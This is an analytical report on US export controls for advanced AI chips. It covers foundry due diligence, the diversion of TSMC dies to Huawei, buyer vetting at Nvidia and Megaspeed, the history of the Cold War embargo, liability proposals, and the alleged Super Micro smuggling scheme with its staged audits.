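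Novruz (2026), in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*, reports that the penalty was twice the value of the transactions, the legal maximum. If such sales earn a 30% profit, or $38 million, a company that weighs only the money will be deterred when it expects more than a 15% chance of paying the penalty. But if refusing the sales would lose it a customer worth $250 million in future profit, the penalty hardly deters it even when detection is certain. BIS can also deny export privileges, which is a stronger penalty. It imposed a three-year denial on Applied Materials but suspended it as long as the company pays the fine and completes two audits. Enforcing the denial would also have hurt the chipmakers that depend on Applied Materials. The company said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without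 action.

TSMC is even harder to threaten. It is investing $265 billion in American chip manufacturing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. Nvidia has no other foundry that could quickly replace it. Washington can fine TSMC but can't credibly threaten to put it out of business, so TSMC can bargain over the rules.

Enforcement in TSMC's case also depends largely on American law. As of October 2026, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, though its government planned to make them punishable by up to five years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

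### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The United States has severely restricted Huawei's access to advanced chips since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to BIS in August 2026 that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

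Moolenaar, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, values the wafers at roughly $500 million and puts the number of dies in the millions. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote more cautiously of "potentially millions". The value and the quantity are at least consistent. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer and 60 usable dies per wafer, $500 million would buy 3 million dies. The 910B uses one such die and the 910C uses two, so 3 million dies would be enough for 1.5 to 3 million processors if Huawei could obtain the memory and packaging.

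Ordinary smuggling is small by comparison. Prosecutors value the allegedly smuggled servers in the Super Micro case at $2.5 billion. At $281,000 per server, the figure in the Lui indictment, that is about 8,900 servers, or 71,000 chips. Nvidia's chips are more powerful than Huawei's, but not by enough to make up the difference. A failed control at a chokepoint can therefore let through far more chips than any reseller handles.

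TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo as soon as the matter became public, and the US government later blacklisted Sophgo, according to Tweakers' Dutch summary of a Reuters report. Moolenaar says TSMC has also cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. In April 2025, Reuters's sources said TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The legal maximum is twice the transaction value, which would also be $1 billion if the $500 million estimate is right. Sixteen months later, Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in his letter.

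Neither Moolenaar nor Warren accuses anyone at TSMC of taking a bribe. Sophgo didn't need to pay one, because it was a paying customer and TSMC could accept what it said about itself. The order was worth well under 1% of TSMC's sales over 2023 and 2024, so the company as a whole had little reason to take the risk knowingly, but a sales team on commission might still prefer not to question the customer's account.

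TSMC's position as a chokepoint did not stop the front company, but it helped afterwards. Few factories could have made the die, so investigators had few manufacturers to consider. Once they had identified TSMC, it was able to close the route by its own decision.

### Making the foundry assume the worst

Before 2025, a Chinese company or its front could simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user, as Moolenaar describes it. BIS responded that January with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, published as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule makes foundries and packagers presume that any logic die from a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted AI chip. (Fewer nanometres mean a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.) JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control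 Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

- a designer that counts as "approved" or "authorized" attests that the chip is below the performance limit;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and verifies the number of transistors;
- an approved outside packager does the packaging and verifies the number.

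A transistor count is harder to fake than a customer's description because it concerns the physical chip. But the packager that counts the transistors profits from the chips it clears and could lose the order if it reports too many. The rule moved the decision from one interested party to another, though BIS could choose which packagers to approve.

The rule also had a legal weakness. Warren points out that it had no licence requirement of its own and relied on the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and Warren argues that this restored the conditions Huawei had exploited. Moolenaar calls the weakness an ambiguity, and writes that to his committee's knowledge foundries including TSMC had followed the rule throughout. If so, they followed it for more than a year while its legal force was in doubt, presumably because they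 had a lot to lose. But Moolenaar also asked BIS whether it had found any diversion, so he evidently could not rule it out.

In June 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked BIS to deal with overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms, the Miami Herald reported. They worried that these subsidiaries could openly order custom chips from TSMC.

The November 2026 rule addresses both problems. It requires a licence worldwide for advanced chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, according to Holland & Knight. It also gives these designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Affected Chinese customers can no longer rely on an outside packager's check, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung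 Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*.

TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says TSMC has halted some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below for customers without an American licence. That leaves Chinese designers mostly with the much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it was aware of the rules and would comply.

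This also burdens harmless buyers. TSMC makes smartphone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and an industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license such chips, but that the process could cause significant delays. Holland & Knight note that designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorised, so any that BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption.

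The next front company like Sophgo will have to appear less connected to China. A designer with headquarters in Taiwan can still qualify as authorised, which makes a convincing front there more valuable than before. But the Foundry Due Diligence Rule requires foundries to vet authorised designers and send BIS quarterly reports. If BIS staff read those reports, they should be able to spot a young company that orders tens of thousands of wafers for a product nobody has seen on sale.

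### How long the concentration may last

A chokepoint loses its value once China can make the restricted product itself. SMIC has no EUV machines, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it has used DUV machines to make 7- and even 5-nanometre chips, with a much lower share of usable chips than TSMC. In November 2026 the Financial Times still described capacity constraints at SMIC, according to Asianet Newsable. Sellers were asking $3 million for a smuggled Nvidia server that month, which is some of the strongest evidence that Chinese chips remain scarce or inferior.

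China's memory industry may be closer to catching up, at least in ordinary memory. A worldwide shortage in 2026 led American companies to look for new suppliers, and in *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), two lawmakers urged the Commerce Secretary not to let those companies buy from Chinese makers. The shortage gives Chinese makers customers and revenue as they try to catch up. But HBM is considerably harder to make than ordinary memory, because it requires stacking memory dies and connecting them through thousands of tiny vertical channels.

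Stockpiles also delay the effect of a control. Lind and Mastanduno describe how Washington announced restrictions before its allies did, and Chinese firms stocked up on DUV machines, chips and chemicals in the interval. They also ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024, including versions that Nvidia had weakened to meet the rules then in force. China may also still be able to buy new machines. In April 2026 Moolenaar cited reports that ASML planned to begin shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026).

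Lind and Mastanduno go further and argue that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American chips, and their money helps Huawei develop better ones. Scarcity also gives engineers a reason to do more with less. Lind and Mastanduno's examples include DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that in January 2025 appeared to rival leading American models although its developer had used fewer and weaker chips. Another is the practice of linking many permitted chips to replace a few banned ones, which they accept is expensive. One expert they cite estimated that a Chinese firm could need 3,000 or more H800s, a weakened Nvidia chip, to do the work of 1,000 H100s.

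Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lind and Mastanduno list the Ascend 910B among SMIC's achievements with DUV machines, but TechInsights found a TSMC die when it took the chip apart, so at least part of the apparent substitution was evasion. In House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), Moolenaar likewise says the available evidence suggests that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea. He has an interest in showing that the controls work, but the teardown supports him on the die. The DeepSeek example is also ambiguous, because a company with more chips can use the same efficient methods and get further.

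China's wish to replace American chips does not depend entirely on American bans. Chinese customs held up H200s that Washington had already approved, which is hard to explain if Beijing were content to keep buying whatever it could get. A ban probably still strengthens the motive, and nobody can observe how fast Chinese chipmakers would have progressed without one.

In August 2025, Moolenaar proposed a compromise: selling China chips that are only slightly better than the best it can make at scale, while holding its total AI computing power to 10% of America's, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025). Chinese buyers would then have less reason to choose Huawei. To set the limit on chip performance, officials would have to know what China can make at scale, and the Sophgo case shows how easily they could get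 that wrong. If they had credited Huawei with making the TSMC dies, they would have set the limit too high.

### What the Cold War embargo achieved

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the longest test of technology controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc, and it lasted until 1994. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, judge that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but call enforcement its greatest weakness. Lind and Mastanduno accept that it plausibly helped the West keep its lead, but think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread new technology mattered more.

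Estimates of CoCom's effect vary widely. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they cover overlapping periods and differ too much for either to establish how well CoCom worked.

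Galeev and Sastry's more favourable verdict on the embargo could be right even though many Western computers reached the Soviet Union, because the Soviets used them badly. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM machine, sometimes outbidding one another. An embargo that makes each computer expensive and hard to replace does more damage to a buyer who wastes them. Lind and Mastanduno describe China as a much less wasteful buyer, with competitive firms that quickly absorb what they get, so the same amount of leakage would probably help China more.

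CoCom also shows how insiders behave when several firms can supply the same thing. The KGB bribed customs and trade officials, placed agents in Western companies and set up dummy firms. In CoCom's best-known failure, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar machines. According to Galeev and Sastry, the export paperwork described the Norwegian items as spare parts for a civilian plant and the Japanese machines as older, unrestricted models. Applied Materials' staff similarly worried about losing SMIC to competitors. ASML can't use that excuse for selling EUV machines, because no other company makes them.

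A narrow list of controlled goods helps for the same reason. Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it concentrated on militarily important goods. By the 1980s the Pentagon was insisting on controls for personal computers that, in The Economist's words, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". Governments also sought exceptions for their own exporters, and these reached thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. Each exception required an official's decision, and an exporter stood to profit from it.

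## Vetting sellers and buyers who gain from not knowing

TSMC relied on what Sophgo told it when it made dies for the company. Companies that sell finished servers also rely on what their buyers tell them. Their main safeguard is the know-your-customer check, in which a seller looks into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. The seller pays for this check, and usually loses money if it then refuses the order.

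### When shipping pays better than asking

Suppose a seller has an order in hand. It can ship at once, or it can first make an inquiry that is certain to expose a smuggler. The better choice depends on five quantities:

- V is the profit on the order;
- k is the cost of the inquiry;
- s is the probability that the buyer is a smuggler;
- d is the probability, if the buyer is a smuggler, that the authorities discover the diversion and prove that the seller had knowledge of it;
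- L is the penalty.

A seller that ships without asking earns V and faces an average penalty of sdL. One that asks pays k and gives up the profit if the buyer is a smuggler, so it earns (1 − s)V − k on average. Asking pays at least as well when:

dL ≥ V + k/s

Suppose a hypothetical $100 million order has a 1% chance of coming from a smuggler, and an inquiry into the buyer costs $50,000. The penalty is twice the value of the order, as in the Applied Materials settlement. A chip designer that keeps 60% of the price as profit gains from asking only if d, the chance that a sale to a smuggler is penalized, is at least 32.5%. For a reseller that keeps 5%, the threshold is 5%. The maximum penalty depends on the price of the goods, not on the profit, so it deters a low-margin reseller much more easily than a high-margin designer.

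Either threshold may be unattainable, because d depends on both discovery and proof. If the authorities trace one diverted order in five and prove knowledge in a tenth of those cases, d is only 2%.

This calculation overstates the designer's temptation when chips are scarce. If the designer can sell the refused chips to the next customer at the same price, V is close to zero and the threshold falls to 2.5%. But the salesperson who gives up the order may lose the commission to whoever serves the next customer.

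Nvidia's position on the H200 licences suggests that it expected vetting customers to be expensive. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays Semafor's reporting on draft conditions that would require sellers to know their cloud customers before shipping and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, reportedly called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer, and the company pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. BIS replied that agencies routinely work with companies on licence conditions, which often change in response to legitimate business concerns. Even a threshold of a few thousand chips would have missed a buyer like Janford Realtor, the alleged front company in Tampa, and a larger smuggler could split its order among several front companies.

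### What public records showed about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the best-documented example of a buyer that needed vetting. Nobody has proved that it diverted any chips, and it says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traced it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. In 2024 Megaspeed committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year. Its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits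 Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*.

Megaspeed's accounts alone should have led a seller to ask who was paying. At the end of 2023 the company had $33 million in assets and no revenue, and it was about to promise to pay Nvidia sixty times that sum. A year later it had $3 billion in assets, but its cash-flow statement for 2024 recorded only $844,555 of investment. A company can buy equipment on credit or through a subsidiary, so these figures don't indicate smuggling, but they suggest somebody else was financing the purchases.

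Corporate records point to the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one source of Megaspeed's finance. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) established that in June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is Alibaba. Culper Research alleges that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars to Megaspeed through Apex. Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, so it stood to profit if people believed this, but the pledge is on record. A seller that checked only Speedmatrix's shareholders would have found a Singapore parent, and would have had to check its lenders as well to find Alibaba.

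The loan could have been innocent. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba was a major customer of Megaspeed's cloud service, and in 2024 a Chinese company could generally rent computing in Malaysia lawfully. A customer might well lend its supplier the money for the machines. But if Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, the seller would have needed a licence even for a delivery to Malaysia, so who owned Megaspeed mattered more than who lent it money. Its only shareholder was Swiftdata, a Singapore company set up in October 2023 with a single director.

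Public registers can also fail to show who runs a company. Singapore's records show that Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang) was a director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023. But Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, and American and Singaporean officials interviewed her as its chief executive that summer. A seller that relied on the register would have thought she was only a former director while Megaspeed was making its largest purchases.

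Jensen Huang told senators that he had not reported his relationship with her to Nvidia's board or to the government. The relationship was a conflict of interest because it gave the head of the company a private reason to be lenient with a customer. Compliance staff who didn't know about it could not take it into account.

### The unopened boxes and the no-sale list

The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to a joint Commerce and Justice department statement cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. BIS agents and Singaporean officers then carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed.

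At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang gave a different reason for the listing. Nvidia had been looking into its shipments to Megaspeed, and "we got the impression they didn’t want us to look at all the boxes", he said, according to The Korea Times. Huang said Teter then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list. His account may be true, but the investigators' request came only a month before the listing and could equally have prompted it.

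Teter gave a later date, saying he had directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). That document is a summary by the committee's Republican majority, not a transcript. There may have been a narrow block in June and a broader one in October, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

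Megaspeed was still receiving Nvidia hardware in November 2025. Malaysian trade records for that month, reported by Bloomberg and relayed by Freedom Bunker, list at least 17,544 GB300 processors worth about $787 million. Nvidia maintains that it cut off all sales and shipments in June. Bloomberg also reported that the sales Nvidia disclosed to the government fell about 50,000 chips short.

Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that supply South-East Asia about the block. If so, a server maker could have kept filling Megaspeed's orders in good faith, which may help explain the November imports. It would explain the missing 50,000 chips less well, because the investigators had also asked about indirect sales.

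Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have regarded a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips fill about six servers, and a careless stocktake could miss that many in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. But one of the four shipments in the Janford indictment consisted of exactly 50 chips, so a seller with this tolerance could overlook an entire smuggled shipment.

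In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would divert them. He also said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. At the hearing, he said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. These denials concern belief, but the legal test of knowledge also covers wilful avoidance of the facts. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" after questioning him in private. The phrase echoes the legal test but is a politician's opinion. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia but does not view it as a target.

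*Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Mast also said Teter's testimony "absolutely" contradicted Huang's. Nvidia says Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's. The two accounts differed over who was responsible for export compliance. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, concluded that the company "had no real person in charge" of it, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*.

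The investigations have not led to any public charge against Megaspeed. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said the police had questioned Alice Huang and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", though the inquiry into the company continues (The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*). Bloomberg has found evidence of restricted Blackwell chips in a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. That strengthens the suspicion but doesn't establish that the chips came through Megaspeed.

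On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with Apex and other companies. Alibaba says Apex was listed in error and never diverted restricted chips. Commerce had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing. A seller that checked only the Entity List would have cleared Megaspeed throughout those months.

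### The buyers on paper

The table compares what sellers in criminal cases heard about their buyers with what prosecutors say was happening. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, and its *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes the Janford case. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* covers the charges against Greg Lui, the California computer dealer, and its *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek* covers a Singapore fraud case. Apart from the guilty pleas, everything in the table is an allegation.

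| Case | Declared buyer | Route | Value or quantity | Warning sign | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Customers in the US or in countries that needed no licence | US warehouses, then China and Hong Kong | At least $160 million | More than $50 million in transfers from China; false "SANDKYAN" labels | Alan Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two others charged by December 2025 |
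| Janford | Janford Realtor, Tampa | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s delivered; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | A property company with no property deals | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Lui | Permitted users in countries that needed no licence | Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million | False paperwork about the final user | Charged, October 2026 |
| Singapore | In one instance, a company called Luxuriate Your Life | Singapore | Not stated | A name with no obvious link to computing | Three men charged with fraud, early 2025 |

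Some of these warning signs appear only after the sale. In the Gatekeeper case, workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels after straw buyers had obtained the chips. The seller couldn't have seen the relabeling, though a bank or supplier that traced the payments might have noticed money arriving from China.

One of the four defendants ran the Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied the chips. Whoever sold to that company saw an ordinary American electronics business, and could have caught the conspicuous Janford name only by also asking who the next buyer was.

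In Lui's case, asking which data centre in Malaysia or Singapore would receive the servers, and whether that data centre expected them, would have been more useful than checking whether the order fit the buyer's business. The buyer was a computer dealer, so an order for servers would have passed that check.

The Singapore charges show why a seller should get the buyer's answers in writing. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its prosecutors could still charge the men with deceiving a server supplier. A signed promise not to resell can give a foreign prosecutor a case if the promise was false. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan also indicted nine people over exports of B300 chips to China. Taiwan had not yet made such exports a crime in themselves, so written evidence of deception may have mattered there too.

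### Checking the buyer before and after the sale

A check should begin with the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the buyer. The seller traces each shareholding up to named individuals or a listed company, then asks who lends the buyer money, who guarantees its debt and who makes its decisions. If Megaspeed had refused to say who owned or controlled Swiftdata, Nvidia could have declined to ship without having to prove anything.

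The answers also need updating. In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address to a unit that an interior design firm says it has occupied for more than four years. The firm's co-founder told The Straits Times that he knew nothing of Swiftdata, although the two companies share a company secretary. A check in 2024 couldn't have caught the new address, but a yearly review would have.

The seller should next compare the order with the buyer's business and power supply. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, or perhaps 13 with cooling, so a buyer who orders 1,000 servers needs about 13 megawatts. A buyer with only 3 megawatts could run about 230 of them and would have to store the rest, install them later or pass them on to someone else. The GB300 processors that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 would need roughly 33 megawatts before cooling, assuming 72 processors and about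 135 kilowatts per rack. A seller can ask the buyer which building has that much power and confirm the answer with the utility.

A dishonest buyer can get around this by showing the same power contract to three server builders, each of which would find it adequate for its own order. Catching this requires adding up all the orders that rely on the same contract, and BIS is better placed to do that than the builders, which compete with each other and don't share their order books.

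The people who do these checks shouldn't depend on the sale for their pay or promotion. According to the House committee's summary, Jay Puri, who runs Nvidia's worldwide field operations, and another senior executive joined Jensen Huang in a 2025 meeting with Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer about the Singapore investigation. Teter understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what’s going on", and he then contacted BIS. Nvidia says he did so to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. Even if that is true, a company should not let executives who gain from a suspect customer's orders decide how to handle that customer.

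In practice, compliance staff would earn a fixed salary and could stop any shipment, and no sales executive could overrule them. The company could also withhold part of each commission until a later check finds the servers in place. If a salesperson earns a $1 million commission on a $100 million order and the company withholds half for a year, the salesperson stands to lose $500,000 if the servers are missing. But that also gives the salesperson a reason to prefer a lenient check, so someone else must choose the inspector.

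Nvidia's recent reforms partly address the problem. During Huang's brief absence in November 2026, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export control, advised by outside experts, and had its trade compliance team report to both the committee and the interim chief executive. On 30 November it announced a chief compliance officer and a vice-president for national security, along with checks at customers' sites after shipment (Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks*). It is also requiring cloud providers outside the United States to use its chip-location software.

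When Nvidia reinstated Huang, it said that the new compliance chief would report to a board committee. A week later, it said the compliance chief would report to Huang and the board. Adrian Balfour, who chairs the advisory firm Envorso, considers dual reporting normal but says it matters which line "carries the authority to hire, fire and determine compensation", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. Nvidia did not answer a request to explain why all three new roles report to Huang. If Huang sets the compliance chief's pay, the arrangement is weakest when he has a conflict of interest, as he did over Megaspeed.

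The seller needs notice of any resale. The contract can require each buyer to report the new owner and the serial numbers before a server changes hands, and to impose the same duty on the next buyer. A smuggler will ignore this, but the seller can then act on the breach of contract as soon as a machine turns up in the wrong place. When a chip designer such as Nvidia blocks a customer, it should tell its server builders and distributors the same day and name the customer's subsidiaries. Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five countries. A shared block list can seriously harm an honest company listed by mistake, so it also needs a quick appeals process.

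Intermediaries inside China need the same scrutiny. According to the House committee's summary, Chinese companies asked Nvidia to sell them H200s through two reported front companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, and Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters under the H200 rule because a licence for one Chinese customer doesn't allow every other Chinese customer to use the chips.

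### Liability for failing to prevent diversion

A government could give sellers a reason to do all this by changing what the government has to prove. At present a seller is liable for what it knew or deliberately avoided knowing. Under a "failure to prevent" offence, it would be liable whenever its chips reached a forbidden user, unless it could show that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, for example, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, even if its managers knew nothing, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures against bribery. Britain has since created a similar offence for fraud.

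In the earlier example, the authorities traced one diverted order in five but could rarely prove that the seller knew about the diversion. If they didn't need that proof, a seller that had not asked would face a 20% chance of the penalty instead of 2%. That would be enough to make the reseller start asking, since its threshold is 5%, but not a high-margin designer that can't easily replace the order, whose threshold is 32.5%. For that designer to start asking, the penalty would have to rise from $200 million to $325 million.

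Industry's main objection is that a designer can't see what happens to its chips several sales later. Huang told senators that smuggled chips came from Nvidia's "customers’ customers’ customer", and argued in his written statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He is right about a server that has passed through three honest-looking resellers. The British offence covers only people who act for the company, and a reseller's customer does not act for Nvidia.

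But the objection doesn't fit Megaspeed. It was an official Nvidia cloud partner, a status its relationship with Alibaba helped it secure, according to the Financial Times. Nvidia executives met Megaspeed's managers, and Nvidia staff tried to inspect its boxes. A fair rule could hold each seller responsible up to the first data centre that installs the chips. Beyond that point, the seller would be responsible only for passing on the duty to report resales.

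Sellers have a better complaint about what the government keeps from them. Investigators suspected Megaspeed in 2024 but did not list it until November 2026. When Teter asked BIS about the case, officials reportedly told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. They had good reason to be careful, since a seller may tip off its customer. But if the government withholds its suspicions, it can't reasonably punish a seller for failing to suspect the same customer. It could still punish the seller for ignoring what was in the customer's accounts.

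Stricter liability would also hurt honest buyers. If a sale to a small Malaysian company earns $50,000 but exposes the seller to a large fine, the seller may drop the customer. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had blocked AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. The new licence rule may be enough to explain the block, but honest companies in those countries lose access along with the smugglers.

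The defence of reasonable steps could also protect companies that only produce paperwork. Huang's statement describes a global team that conducts due diligence and looks for red flags, and a company could present such a description in court whatever its team had done. The law would therefore have to specify results that an outsider can verify, such as a named owner, a confirmed power supply and a serial number for every server delivered. It would also need to limit how many missing chips a seller may leave unexplained, and the limit should be below fifty.

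## Inspecting servers so that the check cannot be staged or bought

A seller that has vetted its buyer still has to find out whether the servers stay where it delivers them. It usually sends someone to count them. A smuggler can show that person fake servers or pay them not to look closely. Prosecutors allege that smugglers of servers built by Super Micro, a California company, did both.

### The Super Micro case

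On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

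The main public account is the U.S. Department of Justice's press release from that day, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a South-East Asian firm, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them to Company-1 through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

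Super Micro's compliance staff grew wary as the orders increased. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), they put shipments on hold and began audits, but Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access.

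Super Micro had also received a warning from outside the company. In December 2024, the press reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, and that Nvidia in turn wanted Super Micro and other big distributors to spot-check customers in South-East Asia. City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System cites these reports in a shareholder lawsuit, *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026). When the reports came out, Super Micro replied that it followed all export control requirements.

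At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the price in the Lui indictment, $281,000 each, that is about 1,800 servers.

Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit of Company-1, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the auditors had counted non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. One auditor allegedly did not see the replicas in person. Sun sent photos and videos of them while the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, according to the indictment, as quoted by KION. EconoTimes reports that the auditor was staying with a buyer. The indictment does not charge the auditor.

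Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases. A recording from 18 December, the day before the inspection, allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer. Prosecutors call the staging an attempt to pass the inspection, which does not establish whether the Commerce officer believed it.

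Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he is in Taiwan.

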